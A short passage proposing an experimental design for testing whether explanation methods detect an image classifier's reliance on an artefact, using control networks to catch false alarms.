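Researchers could build a suitable test without much difficulty. They could train a network on images in which some members of a class have only the meaningful feature, some have only the artefact and some have both, so that the network learns to accept either. They would check that it does by inserting each feature separately into images with neither, then give the explanation method only images with both. To catch false alarms, they would run the same method on a network that needs both features and on one that ignores the artefact.
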